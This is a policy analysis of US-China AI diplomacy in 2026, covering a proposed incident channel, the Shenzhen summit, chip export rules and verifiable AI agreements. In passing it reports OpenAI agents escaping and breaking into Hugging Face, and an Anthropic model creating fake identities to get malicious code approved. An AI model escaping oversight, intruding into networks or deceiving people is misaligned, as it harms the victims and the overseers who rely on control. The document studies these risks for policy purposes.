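The passages on AI in the September texts omit some of what the negotiators had discussed. They do not mention misuse or human control, which Xi had raised, and they do not restrict the channel to incidents affecting national security, a limit Bessent had proposed. They also don't commit either government to test a model or share a result. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote on X that the United States was committed to dialogue but rejected "a globalist scheme of control" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident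 channel*). Washington had also asked the G20, the group of large economies, not to govern AI, and nothing in the September texts conflicts with that position.

### What a working incident channel needs

Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some commentators compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The line that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963 was in fact a teleprinter. Its designers preferred written messages because a leader could read them carefully, in a proper translation, before replying. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, some messages between the two capitals had taken many hours to arrive.

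An AI channel would mainly let one government warn the other about a danger in time for the other to protect its own systems, or explain that an intrusion was an accident. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign network looks much like a spy or a military hacker, and the victim has little evidence of an accident except the sender's word. To serve either purpose, the channel needs at least a definition of an incident, a threshold, a named office, a deadline, a way to authenticate messages, protection for secrets and a duty to answer.

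Bengio had asked the Security Council for a common definition of an incident, and the two governments would need one too. Tsinghua CISS, the Chinese partner in the Track 2 dialogue with Brookings, suggests organising the talks around three kinds of risk from the International AI Safety Report: misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions of advanced systems, and systemic risks. Misuse and malfunctions fit the idea of an incident fairly well. Systemic risks, such as the effects of AI on employment, build up over years and don't require an urgent message. CISS's wording also leaves out misuse by governments, which the American delegation complained about in Geneva in 2024. Both sides would find that subject the hardest to discuss.

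Even with a definition, the governments must decide how serious an incident has to be to require a warning. Bessent's phrase about national security could serve as a threshold, but it does not specify whose security counts. If an American AI agent disabled a hospital network in China, that would matter a great deal to Beijing but might not affect American security. The 1986 treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents, which both countries have joined, requires a warning when radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for another country's safety. An equivalent rule for AI would depend on the likely effect on the country receiving the warning.

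Each government needs a named office that is staffed around the clock by people who can understand an alert and reach the right officials. Asia Society found a gap between expertise and authority in both governments, but it would matter less here, because the office would need neither itself if it could quickly reach those who have them. The US State Department already runs a round-the-clock centre that exchanges notices about missiles and other arms control matters with foreign governments. In 2013 the US and Russia agreed to use it for serious cyber incidents too, so it could serve as the American end of the channel.

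American state laws usually set reporting periods of 72 hours or 15 days, which are too long when an AI agent is still moving through foreign networks. A short deadline for a basic warning and a later one for a full account would suit such cases better, because engineers often need days to work out what happened.

The receiving government has to know that a message is genuine. This is harder now that anyone can use AI to imitate a voice or produce a convincing official document. A forged alert could lead a country to shut down healthy systems or blame the wrong party. The two offices would need agreed codes, regular test messages (Washington and Moscow tested their line every hour) and equipment separate from ordinary networks, which might be under attack.

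The incident channel's rules would have to specify what a sender may leave out of a warning and what the receiver may do with the rest. A useful warning often describes a software flaw, and anyone who knows about the flaw can exploit it until engineers repair it. American companies would be especially worried, because since 2021 Chinese rules have required companies to report such flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and American officials suspect that Chinese intelligence services use them. China would have similar reasons to withhold details from the National Security Agency.

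If nobody acknowledges a warning, the sender can't tell whether it was received. A minimal duty to answer would require the other government to confirm receipt promptly. A stronger one would also require it to check its own systems and report whether it found anything.

Neither government's text contains any of these seven things. Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other, and Stan also noted the missing definition. Bessent's phrase provides part of a threshold, but it is an American proposal that China has not repeated in public. On 3 October, a week after the summit, Axios still described the system as something Washington was going to propose (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). The governments had evidently agreed to have a channel before agreeing on what it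 would do. The November exchange would be their first scheduled chance to settle that.

Trump's remarks made it harder to predict how much effort Washington would put into the work. At the start of October he rejected calls to cooperate with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Instead, he announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six large American technology companies. He may see no contradiction with the incident channel, because an emergency line requires much less cooperation than shared safety rules. But clearer support from him could help Treasury officials who want experts from other agencies to work on the channel.

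### How earlier hotlines fared

The United States and China have had several direct lines for emergencies. The equipment has generally worked, but Chinese leaders have often declined to use it when Americans most wanted to talk.

The US and Chinese presidents have had a hotline since 1998. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The US government called the bombing a mistake. President Bill Clinton tried to reach President Jiang Zemin, but Jiang did not speak to him for about a week.

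In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane off Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing at a Chinese airfield. The American ambassador in Beijing spent hours trying to find a senior official who would take his call.

The defence ministries opened their own telephone link in 2008 and agreed in 2015 on how to use it in a crisis, but the written procedures evidently did not guarantee an answer. The link's clearest test came in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately requested a secure call with his counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China refused, and its defence ministry said Washington had not created a proper atmosphere for a conversation.

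Direct contact has sometimes helped. In October 2020 American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared an attack by the United States. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, to assure him that no attack was coming. Li took the call. On that occasion Beijing was the anxious side and had something to learn, and there was no public quarrel that might have made answering look weak.

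The closest precedent for an AI channel is the cybercrime agreement that Barack Obama and Xi made in September 2015. The two governments promised timely answers to each other's requests for information about malicious cyber activity. They also set up regular meetings of ministers to review those answers and a hotline for unresolved cases. Its written terms were much stronger than those of the 2026 AI agreement, since they included a duty to answer and a way to complain about a breach. The ministers' meetings lapsed after 2017 as relations worsened, and the public record contains little about how the hotline performed.

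There are two common explanations for the unanswered calls. One is that Chinese officials can't say anything useful until the top leadership has settled on a position, so answering early carries risks for them and no benefit. The other is that Beijing believes American ships and aircraft would operate even closer to China's coast if Washington could count on a quick call to smooth over any accident.

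The second explanation applies only partly to AI. A line for reporting runaway agents or criminal hackers would not make it safer for the United States to send surveillance planes towards China. When a criminal gang is responsible, both governments benefit if the call is answered. According to the Chinese list of summit outcomes, for example, drug enforcement agencies worked closely together to solve several cases and arrest dozens of suspects in the two countries. But even that kind of cooperation depends on politics. China suspended counternarcotics cooperation in August 2022, along with several military talks, to protest against a visit to Taiwan by the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, and resumed it only after the presidents met in November 2023.

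The first explanation applies fully to AI, perhaps more strongly than to ships and planes. In the first hour after an AI incident, officials may not know whether it was an accident, a crime or an attack by the other government. They are most likely to wait for instructions when they are unsure which it was.

The two militaries also agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). The Chinese text lists this agreement after the eight numbered outcomes, separately from the AI channel. If an AI agent entered a military network, both arrangements would apply, so officials would need to know in advance which line to use.

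### The channel and the Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped agents is a useful test because it did not fit the usual categories. No criminal was involved and no government had ordered it. If the incident channel had existed at the time, officials would have had to answer these questions:

| Need | Question that the published texts leave open |
|---|---|
| Definition | Does an intrusion by one American company's agents into another American company count? |
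| Threshold | Is unauthorised access enough, or must the agents have stolen data or altered a model? |
| Named office | Who in Washington would send the alert, and who in Beijing would receive it? |
| Deadline | Does the clock start when the agents escape, when OpenAI notices, or when it learns whose systems they entered? |
| Authentication | How would Beijing know that the warning came from the US government and not from an impostor or the agents themselves? |
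| Protection for secrets | May Washington leave out the flaws that the agents exploited and the abilities of the model behind them? |
| Duty to answer | Must Beijing confirm receipt, or also report whether it found traces of the agents in Chinese systems? |

China had an interest in the incident, even though it looks purely American at first. Chinese developers publish many of their open-weight models on Hugging Face, and people around the world download them from there. An agent with enough access could in principle have altered a model's files, and every later download would have carried the change. Whether or not this happened, Chinese companies would have wanted to check their files, and they could have done so sooner with a warning.

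Whether they would have received one depends on the threshold for reporting. Under a rule like the one for nuclear accidents, Washington would probably have had to report the break-in, because its effects might have crossed a border. Under Bessent's standard, an American official could reasonably have decided that a contained intrusion into a private company did not affect national security, and sent nothing. The phrase "SI incidents" in the White House text would allow either decision.

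Sensitive details would have been fairly easy to keep secret. A first message could have stated that an American developer's agents had entered a platform hosting Chinese models, listed the dates and the digital traces to look for, and given a contact. Chinese engineers could have searched for those traces without learning how the agents escaped or what else the model could do. A fuller report could have waited until Hugging Face had repaired its systems.

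The duty to answer would have been of some use to the Americans too, because Hugging Face defended itself with a Chinese model and its engineers might have wanted help from the model's developer. The published texts provide for an alert, but it's not clear that either side could also use the channel to ask for assistance.

A harder problem is deciding whether to believe a message sent through the channel. Suppose the nationalities were reversed, and Beijing sent a message explaining that a Chinese laboratory's agents had escaped from a test and broken into an American company. A government that had launched a deliberate attack could send the same message, so American officials would want the developer's logs of what the agents did and who instructed them. Beijing might refuse to share them for the same reasons that Washington would. Without some way to check the claim, the channel could even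 give an attacker an excuse, though a government that used that excuse more than once would soon lose credibility.

Some cases are less clear than the Hugging Face case. In August it emerged that an Anthropic model had created fake identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code, according to ChinaTechNews.com. Officials would report this if they counted any attempt by an AI system to deceive outsiders, but not if they counted only break-ins. If the two governments adopted different definitions, the one with the broader definition would send alerts that the other regarded as trivial, and might later accuse the other of hiding something serious.

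The channel depends on the sending government knowing about the incident. American developers have no federal duty to report one, and the state office that receives reports under California's law has no part in the channel to Beijing. Chinese network operators must report serious cyber incidents to the authorities within hours, so Beijing would probably hear quickly from a Chinese victim. But China's rules for generative AI exempt models that a company uses only internally, and a laboratory whose agents escaped abroad might not report it, hoping that nobody would trace them back. To send timely warnings, both governments would need domestic reporting duties, which in the United States would mean a new requirement for AI companies.

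## The Shenzhen summit of November 2026: guardrails, military decisions and chips

On 10 November 2026, nine days before Trump and Xi met for the third time that year, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke about the AI dialogue in New York to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a non-profit that promotes contact between the two countries. He expected the governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

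This was more specific than anything in the September texts, which mentioned only an exchange of views on risks and benefits. It was also easier to achieve than Bessent's aim in May of keeping powerful models away from criminals, because the two countries can discuss how they test models without restricting them. Both could learn something, since American tests focus on dangerous abilities and Chinese tests on prohibited content.

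Testing methods are sensitive, though, because a good test of hacking ability contains working examples of attacks and reveals which abilities a government can detect. Officials could still discuss how they design a test and what result they consider dangerous without sharing the test questions.

Bessent promised little, and nothing in his reported speech would limit what either country builds. He told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries and said their interests would not always coincide.

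### Trump's guardrails and China's readout

The presidents met on 19 November in Shenzhen during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm encounter. Xi had met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. But the meeting lasted only an hour and also covered trade, farm purchases, Iran and Taiwan, so the two men can't have spent long on AI.

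Trump told NBC afterwards that they had discussed SI and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He added that "we didn't get into the definition". *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", also without details. The difference in wording matters because a minimum guardrail could be a rule that each country sets for itself, whereas a joint one would require an agreement.

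This was vague, but it was a change for Trump. In September he had said he would leave AI "exactly where it is", and at the start of October he had rejected calls to cooperate with China on AI safety.

Trump had spoken against regulation earlier the same day. In a speech to the Asia-Pacific leaders he called SI "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports that the White House press pool quoted him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". The Turkish report, Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), has "globalist" instead of "robust". If Trump said "globalist", he was rejecting rules from international bodies, as he had at the UN. "Robust" would also cover strict American laws. Either wording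 left room for a few light guardrails agreed with one other government.

China's readout focuses on human control. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". In the same readout, Trump calls for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence", an American term that Beijing was evidently willing to print when attributed to him.

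These are reports of what each man said he wanted. The readout uses "agreed" only for a decision to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" between the two countries. That plan could eventually include AI, but the readout does not mention AI in connection with it.

Trump's and Xi's approaches differed in tone but little in practice, since neither proposed a rule for developers, although Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) presented them as contrasting. Bessent's phrase about human judgment was also close to Xi's about human control, and both men were speaking about AI in general.

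### Human involvement in military decisions

The summit's most striking claim came from Bessent alone. On 20 November, a day after the summit, he told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He called this one of the major achievements of Trump's trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries a Reuters report.

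China's readout does not mention military AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

| Point | Who reported it | Form |
|---|---|---|
| The governments will set up an incident channel | Both | Separate published texts, September |
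| The governments will exchange practices for testing models | Bessent | Prepared speech before the summit |
| AI should always remain under human control | China, as Xi's view | Published readout |
| The countries should cooperate more on super intelligence | China, as Trump's view | Published readout |
| Minimum or joint guardrails are a good idea | Trump | Remarks after the meeting |
| Humans must take part in military decisions made with AI | Bessent | Television interview |

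Bessent's account is plausible because China had already taken a similar position in public. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council in September that humans must always keep the final decision in military uses of AI, so Xi would have conceded little by repeating this to Trump. But a position taken at the UN is not a promise to Washington, and it is hard to hold Xi to what he said in Shenzhen if only an American minister has reported it. The 2024 nuclear statement was much narrower, but both governments published it.

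The content of the agreement is also unclear, because Bessent described it in several ways in the interview. He first spoke of "any military decisions", then said that SI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later said that no major operation should begin without a human involved.

Suppose a commander orders an attack with drones that choose their own targets. The last version permits this because a human launched the operation, but the first version might not, because the drones decide whom to strike. Automatic defences raise the same problem. Some warships have guns that can fire at incoming missiles without a sailor approving each shot, and no navy is likely to give those up.

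"Involved" is also a weak word. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a software-generated list of targets is involved, but is hardly making the decision. Fu's "final decision" is slightly stronger because it specifies what the human does.

Existing policies suggest that both militaries could accept the looser versions without changing anything. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not mean that a person must approve each shot. China told a UN weapons conference in 2022 that it considered an autonomous weapon unacceptable if, among other things, nobody could stop it once it had started, and few generals would want such a weapon.

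Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". That would be true of a rule that neither side finds burdensome, but a rule against drones choosing their own targets could affect competition, because a military that kept a human in every decision might react more slowly than one that did not.

### The November exchange and the incident channel

In September the two governments promised to hold the next exchange of their AI dialogue in November. By early December there was no public record of a separate session, a delegation or any results.

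Officials may be counting the Shenzhen summit as the exchange they had promised, since "exchange" is a loose word and Bessent said in his speech that the presidents' meeting would itself advance the dialogue. They may also have met privately or missed the date. Berkowitz had reported the White House as saying that the dialogue would "meet" by November, which suggests more than a few minutes between presidents. The discussion of testing methods that Bessent described would need engineers and officials who run such tests, so an hour-long summit is no substitute for it.

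The silence on AI is more noticeable because the trade talks have moved forward. The Board of Trade, which the two governments had also agreed to create in May, first met by video on 13 November, and China's Commerce Ministry announced the meeting and plans for a working group on agriculture. George Chen of The Asia Group told Ng that farm trade was relatively straightforward compared with AI and chip controls, and that the two sides might want to start with something easy to build trust. He is probably right, but starting with farm trade means leaving AI until later.

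There was no public sign of a working incident channel either. On 10 November, Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish. By early December, neither government had announced an office, a definition of an incident or a test message. The governments would have good reasons to keep individual alerts secret, but less reason to hide that the channel had opened, since they could present it as an achievement.

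Bessent's remarks suggest a use for it. On CNBC he said attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese AI models. If the attackers were criminals, this was the shared problem he had given in May as the reason for talking to China. But he named American companies' technological lead as the best defence, and he wanted to protect that lead partly by restricting chips.

### The chip rule

American export controls cover both AI chips and the equipment for making them. Since 2019, Washington has kept from China the ASML machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print very fine circuits on silicon. Asia Times reports that Washington banned exports of Nvidia's high-end AI chips in October 2022 and extended the limits to some of ASML's older types of machine a year later.

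Trump then loosened the chip controls. In December 2025 he signalled that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China. According to Bessent, the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence in November 2026. Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips remained off limits.

These controls applied to shipping chips to China, but not to renting them in other countries. A Chinese company could rent the same chips in a data centre in Malaysia, for example, and use them over the internet to train a model.

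On 16 November, three days before the summit, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed a rule to close this gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for advanced chips that will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. A company counts as Chinese if its headquarters or its ultimate parent's headquarters is in China, so the rule covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. It also covers companies from other countries under a US arms embargo.

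The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The rule makes it harder for chip factories to show that the processors they make for less-known designers fall outside the controls.

The rule took effect on 19 November, the day the presidents met, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reported a 90-day delay. The law firm's date is more reliable because it worked from the published rule, though parts of the rule may have a grace period.

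The choice of countries is awkward for American diplomacy because the rule treats Singapore, a founding member of the American-led Pax Silica, the same as Brazil and Indonesia, which helped found China's WAICO.

BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, although the Commerce Department issued it. Treasury Secretary Bessent, who leads the AI talks, was therefore asking Beijing to share its testing methods just after his department had restricted Beijing's access to computing power. He had earlier described differences over chips between his department and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, but played them down after the summit.

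The timing had domestic causes too. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned on 12 November after reports of a relationship with someone whom American security services suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China's foreign ministry called the accusation "groundless", and Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November. Morrison Foerster also mentions predictions that Congress would closely examine the administration's handling of chips that reach China illegally. Bessent said Trump and Xi did not discuss the spying allegations.

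### What China wants and what it will not buy

China's government objects to export controls in general, and Xi warned in July against "overstretching" national security in AI. Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times, said China truly wanted access to technology and looser export controls from the AI talks. In the Shenzhen readout, Xi did not mention chips. He asked only that the two sides address each other's concerns on trade, though he had criticised protectionism in a speech the day before.

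Yet China has shown little interest in the chips that Washington does allow. CSIS said in May that the Commerce Department had reportedly licensed some Chinese buyers of H200s, but that none of the chips had reportedly reached China because the Chinese authorities had restricted purchases. In November Bessent still spoke of a "paucity of orders". He put this down to China's effort to build its own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind".

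Beijing's refusal makes sense if it fears depending on American chips more than it fears a shortage. A Chinese developer that built its data centres around the H200 would be exposed to the next change in American policy, and every order would take business from Chinese chipmakers. China probably wants either the best chips or the machines to make its own, and Washington has not offered either.

### Smuggling and distillation

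American officials complain that China gets around the controls. Asia Times reports that Chinese firms imported Nvidia chips through smugglers and shell companies, and rented data centres in South-East Asia to train models. Unlike the smuggling, the renting was largely legal until the November rule.

The person Huang had the relationship with is a former executive of Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore that Nvidia supplies, Inquisitr reports. That connection is not evidence of smuggling, and Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised national security or company secrets, according to The Straits Times.

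A licence does not show where a chip is a year later, and a data centre's operator may not know who ultimately controls a customer, or may prefer not to find out. The new rule therefore depends heavily on honest record-keeping in countries where American inspectors have little authority.

Chip controls do even less to stop distillation, in which a company copies a stronger model's abilities by training its own model to imitate the stronger model's answers. To collect those answers, the company sends the stronger model a very large number of questions, often through many accounts so that the developer does not notice. The training takes some chips, but far fewer than building the same abilities from scratch.

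Three major American developers have reported distillation attacks, according to CSIS. Bessent said in July that the administration was finding evidence that Chinese companies had built their models on American ones. He said the administration did not condone theft of intellectual property. Asia Times reported that Washington might impose sanctions on Moonshot for distilling Anthropic's Fable.

Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, wrote that Chinese open models were now "going toe-to-toe" with American ones and that "the United States' panic makes sense". Asia Times says Chinese commentators broadly agree that more restrictions will only push the country's firms towards self-sufficiency.

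An engineering argument supports this confidence. Chinese developers have used two designs that reduce the computing power needed. Mixture of experts activates only the relevant parts of a model for each request, and sparse attention makes the model concentrate on the most relevant parts of a text. American developers use similar methods, so efficiency alone does not explain how China, with far fewer chips, stays about three months behind. Distillation may well be part of the explanation, but neither government has published evidence that would show how large a part.

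The controls may also have encouraged the copying that Washington complains about. Asia Times reports that firms such as DeepSeek turned to distillation as the controls tightened. But some of them would probably have used it anyway because it is cheap.

### Whether the controls help or harm the talks

Supporters argue that the chip controls make the United States safer. Developers need chips to train a frontier model and to run many copies of it, and chips can't be copied as files can. Bessent's case for an American lead depends on defenders using that lead to repair flaws, and a lead of a few months gives them little time. Chip controls also can't recall a dangerous open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

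Huang and other opponents argue that the controls deprive American companies of a huge market and speed up China's efforts to make its own chips. The H200 episode weakens this argument, because Beijing held back Chinese buyers even after Washington allowed the sales. It does not refute the argument, since Beijing might have been less determined to make its own chips without the earlier bans.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib argues that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal.

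A threat of this kind works only if the other side expects relief when it agrees. The November rule does not fit that strategy well, because Washington imposed it without publicly asking for anything in return, and a Congress worried about smuggling would make it hard to lift. China can also apply pressure through its supplies of rare earths, and the Shenzhen summit did not resolve that dispute.

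Chen Xia predicted in July that the talks would produce "a handful of toothless risk management clauses", and that Washington's policy of containing China would become more obvious after the American midterm elections. The chip rule came 13 days after the vote, so the prediction looks accurate, although the Nvidia scandal could also explain the timing.

CSIS reports that in December 2025 the Trump administration paused planned sanctions over Salt Typhoon, a hacking campaign against US telephone networks that American officials link to China, because some officials feared for the trade deal. A new restriction did not upset relations at the Shenzhen summit, where Xi received Trump warmly three days after BIS filed the rule and still called for coordination on AI risks.

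Technical talks may be more fragile than summits. In the dialogue Bessent described, Americans would explain how they test models for dangerous abilities. The Chinese companies with the most to learn from this include some that Washington accuses of copying American models, and a developer that believes a rival is distilling its products has a reason to keep its testing methods secret.

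## Which agreements on AI risk could hold

Biden and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons. As MacCarthy and Schonander point out, each government already favoured this policy for its own reasons, and diplomats negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. An agreement like that can last for years without inspectors because neither side wants to break it, but it changes very little about what either government does.

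Officials, scholars and company heads have proposed five main agreements on AI risk. An agreement is harder to keep if it requires a government to give something up, because each side then needs to know what the other is doing. The two countries would give up almost nothing by exchanging testing methods, but either could fall behind if it slowed frontier development.

### Sharing methods for testing models

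Singer compares AI testing to crash-testing cars before they are sold. Both countries' tests for AI are new and mostly unstandardised. He wants officials to begin by comparing how they organise red teams, groups that try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the faults before release. MacCarthy and Schonander would add techniques for making models do what users intend and for keeping them inside secure environments. On the Chinese side, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, writing in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, also calls for joint discussions of evaluation and safety testing.

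Better tests would make each country's models safer at home, whatever the other did with the information. The main danger is giving away too much. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) notes that testers need techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and that a developer can use the same techniques to improve a model. The instruction to "think step by step", for example, greatly improved language models' results on many tasks. A precise test of a dangerous ability can also give a developer a target. Singer would therefore keep specialist knowledge in fields such as biology out of the talks, along with the prompts that testers use to make models reveal sensitive data.

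Under an agreement to share tests, a government could cheat by withholding its best ones and sending officials mainly to learn the other side's. Its partner couldn't prove this, but would lose little and could stop sharing at any time. The two governments could also run the same test on the same open-weight model and compare scores. A large difference would suggest that one of them was using a different method or misreporting its results.

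Bessent said in November that he expected an exchange of this kind, and Beijing had asked for technical talks in the summer. This agreement is the most likely to last, because each side benefits from improving its tests even if the other contributes little.

### Keeping dangerous capabilities from non-state actors

Bessent proposed this in May, and Chinese diplomats have made similar demands at the UN. In the DigiChina collection, Lizzi Lee writes that Beijing's fear for its own networks gives it "a real incentive" to support a protocol on misuse. Fudan University observes that Bessent's focus on criminals and terrorists moves the talks away from the two states' own uses of AI and toward a threat that both can describe as shared.

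An agreement would give both countries some protection for their banks and telephone networks. China would risk more by joining, because a serious agreement would have to restrict its companies' open-weight models. The United States would also have to change its policy. MacCarthy and Schonander note that the Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 praised the "geostrategic value" of open models. They suggest joint research instead, since nobody yet knows how to build safeguards that users can't remove from an open-weight model.

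Some kinds of cheating would be much easier to spot than others. If a company published a model's weights, the other government could download the model and test it within days. A government that quietly helped a criminal gang, or ignored it as long as it attacked only foreigners, would be much harder to catch. State and criminal hacking also overlap. In March 2025, American prosecutors charged employees of the Chinese company i-Soon with hacking both for Chinese security agencies and on their own initiative.

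The two governments share the aim but disagree about open-weight models. A modest agreement could still hold, in which each government would test its own companies' models for hacking and weapons-related abilities before release, decide for itself how to respond to the results, and help the other investigate criminals. A promise not to publish powerful models would probably fail as soon as companies in one country saw a commercial advantage in breaking it.

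### A ban on using AI to make biological weapons

Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested such a ban to the Security Council in September. MacCarthy and Schonander include biological weapons in their short list of risks for the US-China AI dialogue. Xiao thinks biology and cyberattacks most deserve attention, because small groups or individuals might gain abilities that only advanced state laboratories used to have.

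Neither country would give up much by agreeing to limit the use of AI to make biological weapons. An engineered germ could spread back to the country that released it, and both governments have already renounced such weapons by joining the Biological Weapons Convention. The greater risk is that officials who compare tests for biological danger could inadvertently teach each other how to cause it.

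A government could break the ban by running a secret weapons programme. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a programme with tens of thousands of staff, which Russia admitted only in 1992. AI could make such a programme smaller and easier to hide. Specialised biology models need far fewer chips than frontier chatbots, so inspectors who watched only the largest data centres would miss them.

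Inspectors could more easily check what AI companies let their customers do. Researchers in one country can send dangerous requests to the other's public models and see whether the models refuse. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses a stricter rule that would require developers to test how much future frontier models increase access to weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any unmanageable risk before releasing the models widely.

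The two governments have made no joint statement on AI and biological weapons, and Trump's 2025 offer to use AI to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention has not led to a public system. The two governments could easily declare a ban on using AI to develop these weapons and would probably keep it, but it would add little without compulsory testing of AI models, which Washington has not accepted. Singer says that some of the most useful measures, such as better physical security at biological laboratories, have to be adopted worldwide.

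### Limits on AI in military decisions

According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans must take part in military decisions. Qi Haotian of Peking University, writing in the same collection as Xiao, suggests a minimal principle that militaries should use AI-enabled weapons only under certain conditions and in certain ways. He also suggests a code of conduct and, perhaps later, limited sharing of each military's methods for testing its software.

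Qi warns that AI speeds up decisions so much that an isolated incident could turn into a confrontation that is hard to contain. Slower decisions would give both sides more time, but could also lose a battle. Qi expects neither government to make concessions on its own initiative, even though both could "win the race but lose security".

Even defining a breach would be hard. Qi notes that both countries are embedding AI at many points in their command systems, so an officer may have the final say after software has filtered the intelligence and ranked the options. A military could also switch its drones from supervised to autonomous mode the night before an attack, and the other side would find out only afterwards, from wreckage or captured records.

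Rules about visible behaviour would be easier to check. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed on how their ships and aircraft should behave near each other, and crews could see a breach at once. The American and Chinese militaries have had non-binding rules for encounters between naval ships since 2014. They could add a rule that drones must keep a certain distance from the other side's crewed ships, whether a person or software is steering them.

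China has not publicly confirmed the Shenzhen agreement, but its stated policy is close to what Bessent described. A general declaration could therefore last, as the nuclear one has. A real limit on autonomous weapons would be much less likely to survive the start of a war.

### A coordinated slowdown at the frontier

In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower frontier development. Leicht and Singer (2026) observed that month, in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, that most institutions, including governments, could not keep up with AI. A slowdown would probably be popular in the United States. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong (josefely, 2026), cites a poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast.

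An agreement to slow AI development would give both countries time to learn how to control AI systems before building more capable ones. The United States would risk losing its lead if China cheated. Amodei, who announced a slowdown at his own company, warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). China would risk staying in second place, which Salib thinks it will never accept. Chinese experts quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) said that Americans on both sides of the debate wanted to contain China's AI development.

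A country could cheat on a halt to AI development by training a model in secret, or by leaving its largest data centres idle while researchers kept improving algorithms on a few chips. Scher (2026) argues in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that a lasting halt would have to cover computing power, algorithms and data, because progress in one can make up for limits on another. Research is especially hard to monitor because some experiments need little hardware and researchers can keep good ideas in their heads. Scher lists 28 possible checks, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code, but some are not ready for use.

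Neither government has offered to slow down AI development. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) judged a sweeping agreement unlikely but thought cooperation on the most dangerous risks might be possible. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) presents a slowdown as equally unlikely, though not impossible. Any slowdown would need strong verification, because a country could gain a great deal by cheating without being caught.

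### How one country could check the other's data centres

Baker and colleagues split verification into two tasks. A verifier has to check that what a country declares about its large computing projects is true, and also that the country has not hidden any others. They describe six largely independent methods:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept data travelling between chips
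- sensors that measure things such as power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

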